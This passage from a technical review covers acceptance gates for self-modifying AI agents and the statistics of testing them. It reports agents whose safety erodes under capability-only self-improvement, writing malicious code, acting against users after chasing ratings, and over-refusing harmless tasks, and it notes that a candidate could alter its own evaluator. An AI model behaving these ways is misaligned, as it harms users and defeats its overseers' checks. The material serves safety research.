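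The agent may also propose changes to its own policy, but only in a format that can express policy rules, such as thresholds and blocked categories, and cannot express edits to the tests. A change that makes the policy stricter takes effect automatically if it passes the tests, while a change that loosens the policy always needs human approval. A program determines which kind of change it is, regardless of how the agent describes it. In Soni's demonstration, the agent proposed lowering the risk-score threshold for notifications from 0.80 to 0.59, and the platform adopted this stricter setting without a human decision. The platform also discards any proposal whose measured effect does not match its predicted effect.

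This asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken tightening mostly makes the agent less useful, and a person can reverse it later, whereas a mistaken loosening can lead to actions that no rollback will undo. But a long series of small restrictions could leave an agent unable to do much. Soni's tests offer some protection by requiring new thresholds to catch more of the bad cases in recorded data without raising more false alarms.

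Over six further releases, the suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and Soni reports that all six original action-safety invariants held unchanged. This is encouraging, but the exhaustive check covers only three of them, and Soni acknowledges that both the system and the test suite are Soni's own.

The model also omits part of the running code, the learned component that assigns risk scores, so a dangerous action with a low score could receive a valid token without violating any invariant. To check that the model matches the code, Soni replays records of the software's behaviour through the model and fails the release if the model rejects one. The model accepted a million such records, but these were synthetic examples of legal behaviour. The result shows that the model permits what it should, but provides little evidence about whether the code can do something that the model leaves out.

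### How safety declines when only capability counts

A gate might seem to need no safety tests if nobody is attacking the agent and every update is meant to make it better at its job. But selecting for capability can select for harm as well. Gong and colleagues measure this effect as

$$\Delta_{sel} = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the rate of harmful actions by candidate $k$, $q_k$ is its share of the proposals, and $p_k$ is its share after selection. If two equally common candidates have rates of 0.10 and 0.30, the average is 0.20. A gate that always picks the second, perhaps because it finishes more tasks, raises the rate by 10 percentage points.

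Shao and colleagues looked for such losses in existing self-improvement methods, most of which optimise only for task success. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers).

| What changed | How | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Models trained on tasks they had generated themselves | Safe responses on several benchmarks | – | Lower for every model |
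| Memory | A coding agent saved strategies from three rounds on SWE-bench Verified | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Seven models received records of past successes and failures in sales, service, medicine and finance | Actions against the interests of users or others, in 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% |
| Tools | Agents wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it in a riskier one | Unsafe handling of the second task, in 25 cases | – | 65.5% |
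| Tools | Agents imported public software containing hidden malicious code | Refusals by the most cautious model | – | 7.3% |
| Workflow | A search over 20 rounds for the best workflow on HumanEval | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The strongest evidence comes from the two comparisons on RedCode-Gen, where the drops are far too large to be chance. The coding agent carried out 0.6% of the requests for malicious code at first and 20.6% after it had read its own notes about fixing software, with no change to its weights. The figures for tools are weaker evidence of decline because there is no earlier measurement to compare them with. The paper's introduction gives the rate of vulnerable tools as "over 76%", but 76% is the result for the worst of eight models.

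How safety declined depended on what changed. In the experiments that changed model weights, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, even though the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Memory could cause a sudden change in behaviour. In a simulation of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable until it gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety collapsed by the next test. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions at each point, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. A gate that tests new code but lets the agent write to its memory freely would not have tested this change.

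The new workflow made three attempts at each problem and chose the best, much like a routine that the Darwin Gödel Machine discovered. When a request is for malicious code, the most complete answer is often the most dangerous. In one case the workflow selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages. Someone reading the workflow would have had little reason to object to it, so a gate needs to test how the whole agent behaves.

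Shao and colleagues tried adding instructions to the prompts. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, far short of the original 99.4%. They recommend that developers run a safety suite on every modified component before it goes live.

### Updates selected for safety as well

Two projects from 2026 built safety into the selection of updates. In SHE, the language model stays fixed while a second model, GPT-5.5, edits the agent's system prompt, safety rules, memory of past failures and tool permissions. If $S$ is the safety score and $U$ the score for usefulness, a candidate harness $\tilde{H}$ replaces the incumbent $H$ only when

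$$S(\tilde{H}) > S(H) \qquad \text{and} \qquad U(\tilde{H}) \ge U(H).$$

Here, an edit must improve safety while meeting a constraint on usefulness. A validity check also rejects edits that improve safety by removing capabilities unnecessarily.

The gate accepted an update in five of 20 rounds. Qu and colleagues then tested the updated harness on 185 held-out tasks. Although the starting harness already included safety measures, the share of successful attacks fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, and unsafe behaviour without any attack fell from 25.7% to 19.8%. The agent also completed 47.6% of its tasks under attack, up from 33.5%.

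SHE's rule requires improvement but sets no minimum level of safety, so a harness that behaves unsafely in about a fifth of ordinary tasks was able to pass. A fixed limit of, say, 5% would have rejected it. The gate also used just 15 tasks, and GPT-5.5 both proposed the edits and judged the results, so the edits may partly suit that judge. The concern about the judge is smaller because the score for harmful behaviour also fell on another benchmark, AgentHarm, from 19.8 to 9.8, with GPT-4o as the judge.

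Updating a set of defences does not always improve it. A version of SafeHarness that learns from experience behaved unsafely less often in ordinary tasks than the fixed version (37.2% versus 42.8%). But attacks on it succeeded more often (19.6% versus 17.1%), and the agent completed fewer tasks under attack (25.4% versus 31.6%). Qu and colleagues did not retrain this version on their own 15 tasks, so comparing it with SHE somewhat favours SHE.

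SafeEvolve updates the weights as well as the harness. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, and refusals of harmful requests on AgentHarm rose from 29.0% to 83.8%. But the score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks also fell, from 83.1 to 71.3.

SafeEvolve's design may explain why the gate did not prevent this loss. With the evolved skills but no training, the score on harmless tasks was 77.5, so almost half of the decline came from harness edits that had passed the gate. The gate tests for loss of usefulness on its own set of tasks, which evidently did not represent AgentHarm well enough. The rest of the decline came with training, which is guided by a weighted reward. SafeEvolve has no accept-or-reject step for weights, so each new set takes effect.

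### Why safety and usefulness need testing together

Safety constraints block useful changes. In the example with the forbidden files, they blocked a gain of 15 percentage points. The idea behind a rejected candidate may still be worth keeping, so SHE returns each rejected edit to the editing model with the reason for the rejection. A later proposal can then keep the improvement and remove the fault.

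How much a constraint reduces an agent's usefulness depends on what the test suite counts as harm. In one of SHE's test cases, the user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app on their phone. The suite treats installing the app as unsafe, so the gate accepted a rule that lets the agent recommend apps but not install them. A cautious developer may want this rule, but it prevents the agent from doing what the user asked, and the safety score counts the change only as an improvement.

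A more serious objection is that an agent can pass a suite of harmful requests by refusing everything. In Mao and colleagues' results for another small model, Qwen3-4B, a real method comes close to this. Each row below gives AgentHarm results, and the "harm score" measures how far the agent complies with harmful requests.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Harm score | Harmful requests refused | Score on harmless tasks |
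|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 7.4% | 43.6 |
| AgentAlign, an existing safety training method | 2.9 | 87.5% | 15.8 |
| Training with SafeEvolve's reward but without its harness | 57.1 | 2.3% | 63.2 |
| SafeEvolve | 15.5 | 71.9% | 63.4 |

A gate that measured only harm would select AgentAlign, which lost almost two thirds of the original score on harmless tasks. The versions in the last two rows score almost the same on harmless tasks, so a gate that measured only those tasks would barely distinguish them, although one has a harm score more than three times as high as the other. SafeEvolve improved on the original in all three columns, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

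The original model refused very few harmful requests, yet its harm score was only 35.0, probably because it couldn't carry out many of them. An update that makes such a model more capable can therefore increase harm even if the model refuses just as often. This is another reason to repeat the safety tests after updates unrelated to safety.

For tasks where an attacker tries to divert the agent, separate averages are not enough either. Suppose one agent finishes the task and resists the attack in half of its runs, and does neither in the other half. A second agent finishes the task but obeys the attacker in half of its runs, and in the other half resists the attack but leaves the task undone. Both score 50% for usefulness and 50% for safety, but the second agent never does what the user needs. SafeEvolve's reward for a single run under such an attack separates the two agents by including a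 product:

$$R = 0.25\,U + 0.5\,S + 0.25\,U S.$$

If $U$ and $S$ are each 1 for success and 0 for failure, the first agent averages 0.5 and the second 0.375. The score is still weighted, and it gives 0.25 to a run in which the agent finishes the task while obeying the attacker. A gate that treats obeying the attacker as a violation would have to check $S$ separately.

Even a gate that uses both measures can let some excess caution through. Mao and colleagues compared agents' failures before and after accepted skill updates. After the updates, agents less often stopped as soon as they noticed an attack, but slightly more runs were safe and left the task unfinished.

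## What passing a finite set of tests shows

The coding agent in the earlier example passed all 40 tests of whether it would open a forbidden file. This shows only that it left the file alone on those 40 occasions. Any conclusion about a 41st occasion requires either a statistical argument about how well the tests represent later use or a mathematical argument about the agent's code.

### Why a clean run is not conclusive

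An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language can receive an unlimited number of different inputs, while a test suite contains a finite number, and good behaviour on one input does not guarantee good behaviour on similar ones. An engineer who has seen a beam hold ten tonnes can be confident that it will hold five, but software fails on specific and non-obvious combinations of events, not when some measurable stress becomes too great, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The search tool that skipped one user's settings folder might have handled thousands of other folders correctly. A pass therefore rules out only the faults that the tests would have triggered.

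The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that tests can reveal bugs but can never prove that a program has none. This is a slight exaggeration, because when a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all. A function of two 8-bit numbers, for example, needs 65,536 tests. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra himself allowed for this exception.

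Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, worked out when a smaller set of tests would be conclusive. They set two conditions on the criterion a tester uses to choose tests. A criterion is reliable if the program passes either all the test sets it allows or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the program is faulty, at least one allowed set exposes the fault. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one allowed set must be correct, because a faulty program would fail at least one allowed set and therefore all of them.

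Finding a criterion that is both reliable and valid is much harder. Suppose a program should double a number but squares it instead. The criterion "test 0 and 2" is reliable because the program always passes, but it is not valid because those tests can't reveal the fault. The criterion "test any one whole number" is valid, since testing 3 would expose the fault, but testing 2 would not, so it isn't reliable. A tester who already knew which mistakes were possible could do better, but the tests are usually meant to find those mistakes.

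Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, used a simpler definition, in which a test set is reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program contains one. Every program has a reliable set, since one input on which it fails is enough for a faulty program and any set works for a correct one. But Howden proved that no algorithm can produce a reliable set for every program, because such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any program is correct, which computability theory shows is impossible.

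Restricting the kinds of program allowed makes the problem easier. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, by Chow, considers only control logic with a finite number of states. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that if two programs belong to a known finite set, finitely many tests can settle whether they are equivalent, and the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the set's size. This is a reason to limit what a self-modifying system can change. An agent that chooses among a thousand combinations of settings is easier to test conclusively than one that can write any code. However, the result helps only if one of the combinations is known to be correct and each always gives the same output for the same input, which is seldom true of language-model agents.

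### When nobody knows the right answer

The argument so far assumes that the tester can recognise a wrong output. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) examines cases where this is impossible or takes too much effort to be practical. If someone writes a program to find an answer that nobody knows, the tester has nothing to compare its output with. A program may also produce more output than anyone can check, or the tester may misunderstand what it should do and approve wrong results.

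These difficulties, known together as the oracle problem, are common with AI agents. An agent may investigate an open scientific question or rewrite thousands of lines of code. Even deleting a file can be helpful or harmful, depending on what the user wanted.

One workaround is to compare the output with that of another program. For a self-modifying system, the incumbent version is always available, and a developer can store its outputs as the expected answers. But those answers will include any mistakes the incumbent makes, so a candidate that corrects a mistake appears to have caused a regression, while repeating it would have passed.

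### What a number of clean tests supports

A developer who cannot rule out failures can still try to limit how often they occur. Suppose that each test fails with the same probability $p$ and that the results are independent. The chance of passing all $n$ tests is then $(1-p)^n$, a formula that Butler and Finelli (1993) use in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The largest failure rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean run is

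$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes all $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is approximately $3/n$. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to $-3$.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 (as many as the tasks in SHE's gate) | 18% |
| 40 (the safety tests in the example) | 7.2% |
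| 160 (as many as the requests in RedCode-Gen) | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

So the agent that passed all 40 safety tests might still open the forbidden file one time in 14. Whether a bound is good enough depends on how much people use the system. An agent that handles a million tasks a day and causes harm in one task in a million will cause harm about once a day. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes about three million tests without a failure.

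As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the 95% means that a system with a failure rate worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the bound, which also depends on how likely that was before the tests.

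A single failure among 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The developer might fix the fault, rerun the failed test and claim 300 passes, but 299 of those passes came from the version before the fix. An imperfect oracle also weakens the bound. If it detects only half of all failures, 300 apparent passes support a bound of about 2%, and a 1% bound requires about 600 passes.

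Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts with almost no information, the probability that a system runs for another $t$ hours without failing, after $t_0$ hours without failure, is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is one in two, and for another 9,000 it is one in ten. Stronger prior beliefs give more optimistic answers, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs rather than from the tests.

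### Very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, applied this reasoning to software on which lives depend, such as flight controls. They considered a requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets it fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy continuously would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

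Running many copies is cheaper than it was in 1993. A million copies would reduce the testing time to about 14 months, though each would have to reproduce real conditions and someone would have to judge the results. The limit is also less severe for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing if testers can check ten inputs a second. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, so this shortcut is seldom possible.

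Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs from an earlier experiment to extrapolate the fall in failure rate as programmers removed bugs. For one program, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the other five ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if we generously assume that the trend would continue.

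Testing finds frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Finding such a fault takes a great deal of testing, and removing it hardly improves the failure rate.

Another possible solution is redundancy. If three programs vote and each is wrong on one input in a million, at least two will be wrong on about three inputs in a trillion, if they fail independently. But people often make mistakes in the same difficult places. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A gate that uses several language models as judges may have the same weakness if the models tend to miss the same errors.

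Software may still be extremely reliable, but testing cannot establish this before use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to have separate safety mechanisms.

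### What self-modification does to the bound

The $3/n$ bound holds only if the tests represent the conditions of use, the results are independent and the system stays the same throughout. These requirements are hard to meet for ordinary software and even harder for a system that modifies itself.

Regression suites favour tests that once exposed faults, so they are not a random sample of use. Passing 300 such tests therefore does not support a failure rate of 1% in practice. Self-modification can also change the conditions of use. An agent that gives itself a tool for sending email will encounter situations that no earlier test included, and users may trust it with new kinds of work. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much less reliable at one site than at another, and that testers have no method for converting a result from one environment to another.

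Results are dependent if one cause affects many tests. Suppose a developer creates 300 tests by writing ten wordings of each of 30 scenarios. If the agent always passes or fails all ten wordings together, the 300 tests give only as much information as 30, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. If the agent has memory, results can also be dependent because what it stores during one test can affect its behaviour in the next.

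Salako and Zhao model dependence between test results with a parameter $\lambda$, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. If $\lambda$ equals the ordinary failure rate $p$, the tests are independent and the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. In the extreme case of $\lambda = 1$, every test has the same result as the first, so the chance of a clean run is $1-p$ for any number of tests. A system with a failure rate just above one in 10,000 would then have an almost 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there were ten tests or ten million.

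Even a small suspicion that test results are dependent can matter. Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that results are positively correlated, and calculated the lowest confidence the assessor could reasonably have that a system meets a target failure rate. As clean tests accumulated, this confidence rose and then fell towards zero. The fall makes sense because even a good system should eventually fail if the tests are independent, so an extremely long clean run begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or the oracle is missing failures. This is a worst case, and the decline disappears if the assessor can rule out positive correlation.

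Self-modification conflicts most directly with the requirement that the system stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. Without other evidence, the developer has to restart the count of clean tests from zero for each accepted candidate. If a system adopts 50 versions a year and each needs a bound of one in 10,000, the developer would need about 1.5 million clean tests a year. If an agent writes to its memory during the tests, the developer may not have a single fixed version to test.

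### How much evidence carries over from the incumbent

Testing a candidate from scratch seems wasteful when it differs from a well-tested current version by only a few lines. Regulators sometimes accept evidence about an earlier product. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before the change, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

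Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much such evidence is worth. Suppose an assessor knows that the incumbent fails on a fraction $p_A$ of the demands on it and has confidence $c$ that the candidate is no worse. If nothing else is known about the candidate, its expected failure rate could be as high as

$$1 - c\,(1 - p_A).$$

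With $p_A = 0.001$ and $c = 0.9$, this is about 10%, a hundred times the incumbent's rate. The result is so high because the assessor has no information about how bad the candidate might be in the 10% of cases where it is worse.

Testing the candidate lowers this worst case quickly, but only down to a limit. In another example, the assessor is 99% sure that the incumbent's failure rate is at most 0.1% and 90% sure that the candidate is no worse. The candidate's worst-case expected failure rate starts at 11%, falls to 0.5% after ten tests without a failure, and reaches about 0.1% after 1,000. It is still about 0.1% after 10,000, because what the assessor knows about the incumbent does not justify a lower figure.

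Littlewood and colleagues show that treating a candidate as if it were the incumbent is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the candidate is an improvement. This seemingly cautious method starts with the incumbent's range of possible failure rates and updates it on new tests. A series of clean tests would soon rule out the possibility that the incumbent is very unreliable. But a candidate only somewhat better than a very unreliable incumbent might fail rarely enough to pass those tests and still often enough to matter. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure rate after 100,000 clean tests is about 26 in a million, whereas this method gives about 9 in a million.

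These calculations assume that the candidate has the same job and environment as the incumbent, and they don't specify where the confidence $c$ comes from. The small size of an edit is not enough to justify that confidence, since changing one line of an agent's instructions can affect everything it does. The gate's own record might help, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record has limited value. If an observer starts with no information and sees $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten good updates in a row, the eleventh therefore has about a 92% chance of being good, assuming it resembles the others.

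Engineers in other fields build trust through small improvements, each tested in use before the next. Littlewood and Strigini think this can work if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. But they cite evidence that some large software systems eventually stop becoming more reliable, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

### What a proof adds

A proof can cover every case. If a developer proves that a program never acts without permission, the result applies even to inputs that nobody thought to test, regardless of how often each input occurs. An exhaustive check of a finite model, such as Soni's check of 291 states, gives the same kind of assurance.

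But a proof applies to a formal description, which may not match the system people run. Littlewood and Strigini regard this possible mismatch as a more fundamental problem than errors in the proof itself, which better tools can reduce. For example, the proof might assume that every action passes through the permission check when the actual software contains another route, so the theorem could be true and the system still unsafe. Mistakes in proofs also matter, and theorems about safety over many changes often assume an error-free verifier. If a proof is wrong, it provides no information about the true failure rate, which could be anything from very low to very high.

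A proof also needs a precise specification. A developer can define "no file opened without permission" precisely enough for a proof, but nobody has defined "does what the user would want" that precisely. For an agent built on a language model, proofs are therefore most useful for the ordinary code around the model, such as the code that enforces permissions. The developer still has to rely on tests to find out whether the agent uses those permissions well.

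Proof is difficult for a different reason when a system has to approve its own successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) considered an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goals. A successor of the same kind will act on its own proofs. The agent cannot foresee all of them, so it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, that system would have to prove its own soundness. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker formal system, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. The obstacle makes such an agent reject good successors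 rather than accept bad ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around it but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. An outside verifier with a stronger formal system avoids this obstacle, although its users still have to trust that system.

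## Controlling errors over a long series of modifications

SAGE's significance test limits the chance of a mistake in one comparison between two fixed versions. A self-modifying system makes a series of comparisons, and the chance of accepting at least one bad change grows with each.

Suppose a developer tests every candidate at the usual 5% level, and none of the candidates makes any difference to performance. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one useless change passes in $k$ tests is

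$$1 - 0.95^k,$$

which comes to 51% after 14 tests, 92% after 50 and 99.4% after 100. This is a worst case, since real improvements cannot be false acceptances and clearly harmful changes pass less than 5% of the time. But an agent that proposes ten edits a day would reach 50 tests in a working week. The 5% applies to each test separately and guarantees nothing about the agent's lifetime.

### Sharing out an error budget

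A developer can instead set an error budget, $\delta$, for the whole series and give each test a share of it. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the events are dependent. So if the shares add up to 5%, the probability of any false acceptance is at most 5%.

With a limit of 100 tests, each could run at a level of 0.05%. An agent that keeps modifying itself has no last test, so the shares have to shrink fast enough for an endless series to have a finite sum. One suitable schedule gives test number $k$ the level

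$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

The second part of each term cancels the first part of the next, so the first $K$ levels add up to $\delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{K+1}\right)$, which is always below $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

*PACE* (2026), which proposes a test for single acceptance decisions, argues that such budgets run down so quickly that the gate misses real improvements. How serious this is depends on how much evidence each test can collect.

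### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues built a complete acceptance procedure, the Statistical Gödel Machine, around an error budget. It requires only statistical evidence that the candidate scores higher than the incumbent on a declared measure, not the proof that Schmidhuber's machine requires. The claim is also much weaker, because it compares the two versions as they stand rather than the machine's whole future with and without the rewrite.

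In the September 2026 version, the system may search for candidates in any way it likes and screen them on development data. After choosing one, it freezes that candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test. It then reserves the level $\alpha_k$ before seeing any results, runs both versions on newly drawn tasks and records the difference between their scores on each task. If the evidence is strong enough for that level, the candidate becomes the incumbent. A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its $\alpha_k$, and a restart must not set $k$ back to one.

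The candidate must be tested on fresh tasks because the search picked it for its good score on the development data, and some of that score is probably luck. Reusing old test tasks requires a further correction. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) makes this correction by dividing the error budget among all possible histories of decisions.

Freezing a model also makes clear that the test results apply to that model, not to the recipe used to train it. Even if the model beats the incumbent, another run of the same recipe might produce a worse one, so the developer would have to compare several training runs before adopting the recipe.

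The proof of the guarantee is short. Let $H_k$ be the event that the candidate in attempt $k$ is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the gate adopts it. The test must be valid whatever happened in earlier attempts, so that a candidate that is no better passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$. The union bound then gives

$$\Pr\left(\bigcup_{k} (H_k \cap A_k)\right) \le \sum_{k} \Pr(H_k \cap A_k) \le \sum_{k} \alpha_k \le \delta.$$

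The attempts do not have to be independent. This matters because a self-modifying agent learns from earlier results and builds each candidate on the versions it has already adopted.

If the measure stays the same and the system changes only through the gate, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every adopted change is a real improvement, so the true score never falls and bio-creep on this measure is ruled out. A gate that rejects every change would also satisfy this guarantee, so the guarantee does not ensure progress.

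The guarantee covers only the average score on the declared measure, so a developer with a safety constraint would need a separate test for it, with its own share of the error budget. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate cannot alter the evaluator or the record of how much of the budget has been used, and that the tasks still represent what users do.

### How much evidence the budget requires

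Suppose each version scores between 0 and 1 on every task, and the gate compares them on $n$ tasks, with $n$ fixed in advance. Let $\bar{X}$ be the candidate's average advantage. A simple valid rule is to adopt the candidate if

$$\bar{X} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{n}} > 0.$$

If the candidate's true gain is $\mu$, this rule accepts it with probability at least $1 - \beta$ whenever

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

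Take a true gain of 0.1, which is ten percentage points if every task is simply passed or failed. For an 80% chance of acceptance, $\beta = 0.2$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first attempt has $\alpha_1 = 0.025$, and the formula gives

$$n > \frac{2}{0.01}\,(1.921 + 1.269)^2 \approx 2{,}030.$$

The same calculation for other attempts gives the following:

| Attempt | Level | Pairs of runs needed |
|---|---|---|
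| A single test at 5%, with no budget | 0.05 | 1,800 |
| 1st | 0.025 | 2,030 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 3,270 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 4,540 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.00000000000005 | 9,260 |

The number of pairs grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the level. The size of the gain matters far more. For a true gain of 0.01, even the first attempt needs about 203,000 pairs. These sample sizes are sufficient for this rule, but a sharper test might need fewer pairs.

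A developer might hope to save runs by checking the results as they arrive and stopping early. This would break the rule above, because every look is another chance to be fooled. Wu and colleagues also give a test that allows repeated looks, which works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate in each comparison, so that after $n$ comparisons with score differences $X_i$ the money has grown or shrunk to

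$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i).$$

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets do not make money on average, and the chance that $E_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. The gate can therefore check $E_n$ any number of times and accept the candidate as soon as it reaches $1/\alpha_k$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this threshold is 40 units on the first attempt and 2,200 on the tenth.

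### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tested the procedure on a small numerical problem for which they could calculate the true value of every change. The system adjusts the settings of a routine that approximates integrals, and its score is the share of 36 integrals that the routine approximates within a set tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. In the table, a wrong adoption is any adopted change that did not improve the true score.

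| Rule | Runs with a wrong adoption | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only, on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Ordinary 5% test after screening | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Error budget after screening | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

The error budget eliminated the wrong adoptions seen with screening alone and raised the final score by almost two points, but it required 8.9 times as many evaluations. The ordinary test did as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so the experiment supports careful testing but provides little evidence for the budget itself. With a stricter tolerance, even screening made no wrong adoptions, and all three gates that allowed changes ended with the same score.

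A second simulation contained more useless changes, so the budget had more potential errors to prevent. Across four settings, 3.4% to 4.0% of runs wrongly adopted a change under the ordinary test, and the budget reduced this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Almost all the adoptions it prevented were of changes with no effect. Under the ordinary test, at most one run in 2,000 adopted a harmful change.

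This protection also blocked real improvements. The number of improvements adopted per run fell only from 5.4 to 5.0 where the largest available gain was 0.25, but from 1.3 to 0.3 where it was 0.10, which supports the objection in *PACE*. Each test could use at most 512 pairs, far fewer than the formula calls for. At the tenth attempt, the test had only a 4.6% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 once the candidate had passed screening. Even the best possible test on 512 pairs would have had only a 14.6% chance, so the main problem was too little evidence for such a strict level.

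However, the budget's guarantee holds for any sequence of proposals, an advantage that these simulations cannot show. It covers sequences much longer than the simulated ones, and sequences from an agent that has become good at producing useless changes that pass the screening.

Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each round, they trained the current model further at three learning rates, chose the version that did best on development images, and compared it with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images.

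In the first round, the candidate was right and its parent wrong on 3,941 draws, while the parent was right and the candidate wrong on 954. The gate accepted the candidate, and accuracy on a further set of images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but on the fresh draws it alone was right 401 times and its parent alone 405 times, so the gate rejected it. On the further set, it was only 0.04 points more accurate than its parent, so rejecting it lost little.

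An ordinary 5% test would also have rejected the second candidate, and two decisions are too few to show whether the error rate holds over a long series. They do show that the test can take much less time than developing the change, since each comparison took about half a minute of computing, while training and development testing took about four hours. Wu and colleagues no longer count the adoptions reported in some older experiments on another image set and a simulated lunar lander, because the recorded bounds do not support them.

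### Related gates

The basic idea goes back to high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from rewards. The method estimates how well a new policy would do from records of an earlier policy in use. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a typical version of the rule. For each candidate, the developer calculates

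$$V - C\sigma,$$

where $V$ is the estimated value, $\sigma$ its standard error and $C$ a number that sets the degree of caution. The candidate with the highest result replaces the current policy, unless none of them beats the current policy's value. In an experiment with a simulated car on a hill, less cautious settings gained more because most candidates were good, much as the "Blind" policy did in Feng and colleagues' simulations.

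High-confidence policy improvement already allowed for repeated updates. Feng and colleagues' BAC policy, with an unlimited window, also bounds the probability of ever approving a bad update. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both and do not claim new statistics. They contribute a procedure that combines existing tools and specifies what the system freezes, when it uses its budget and which version it then runs.

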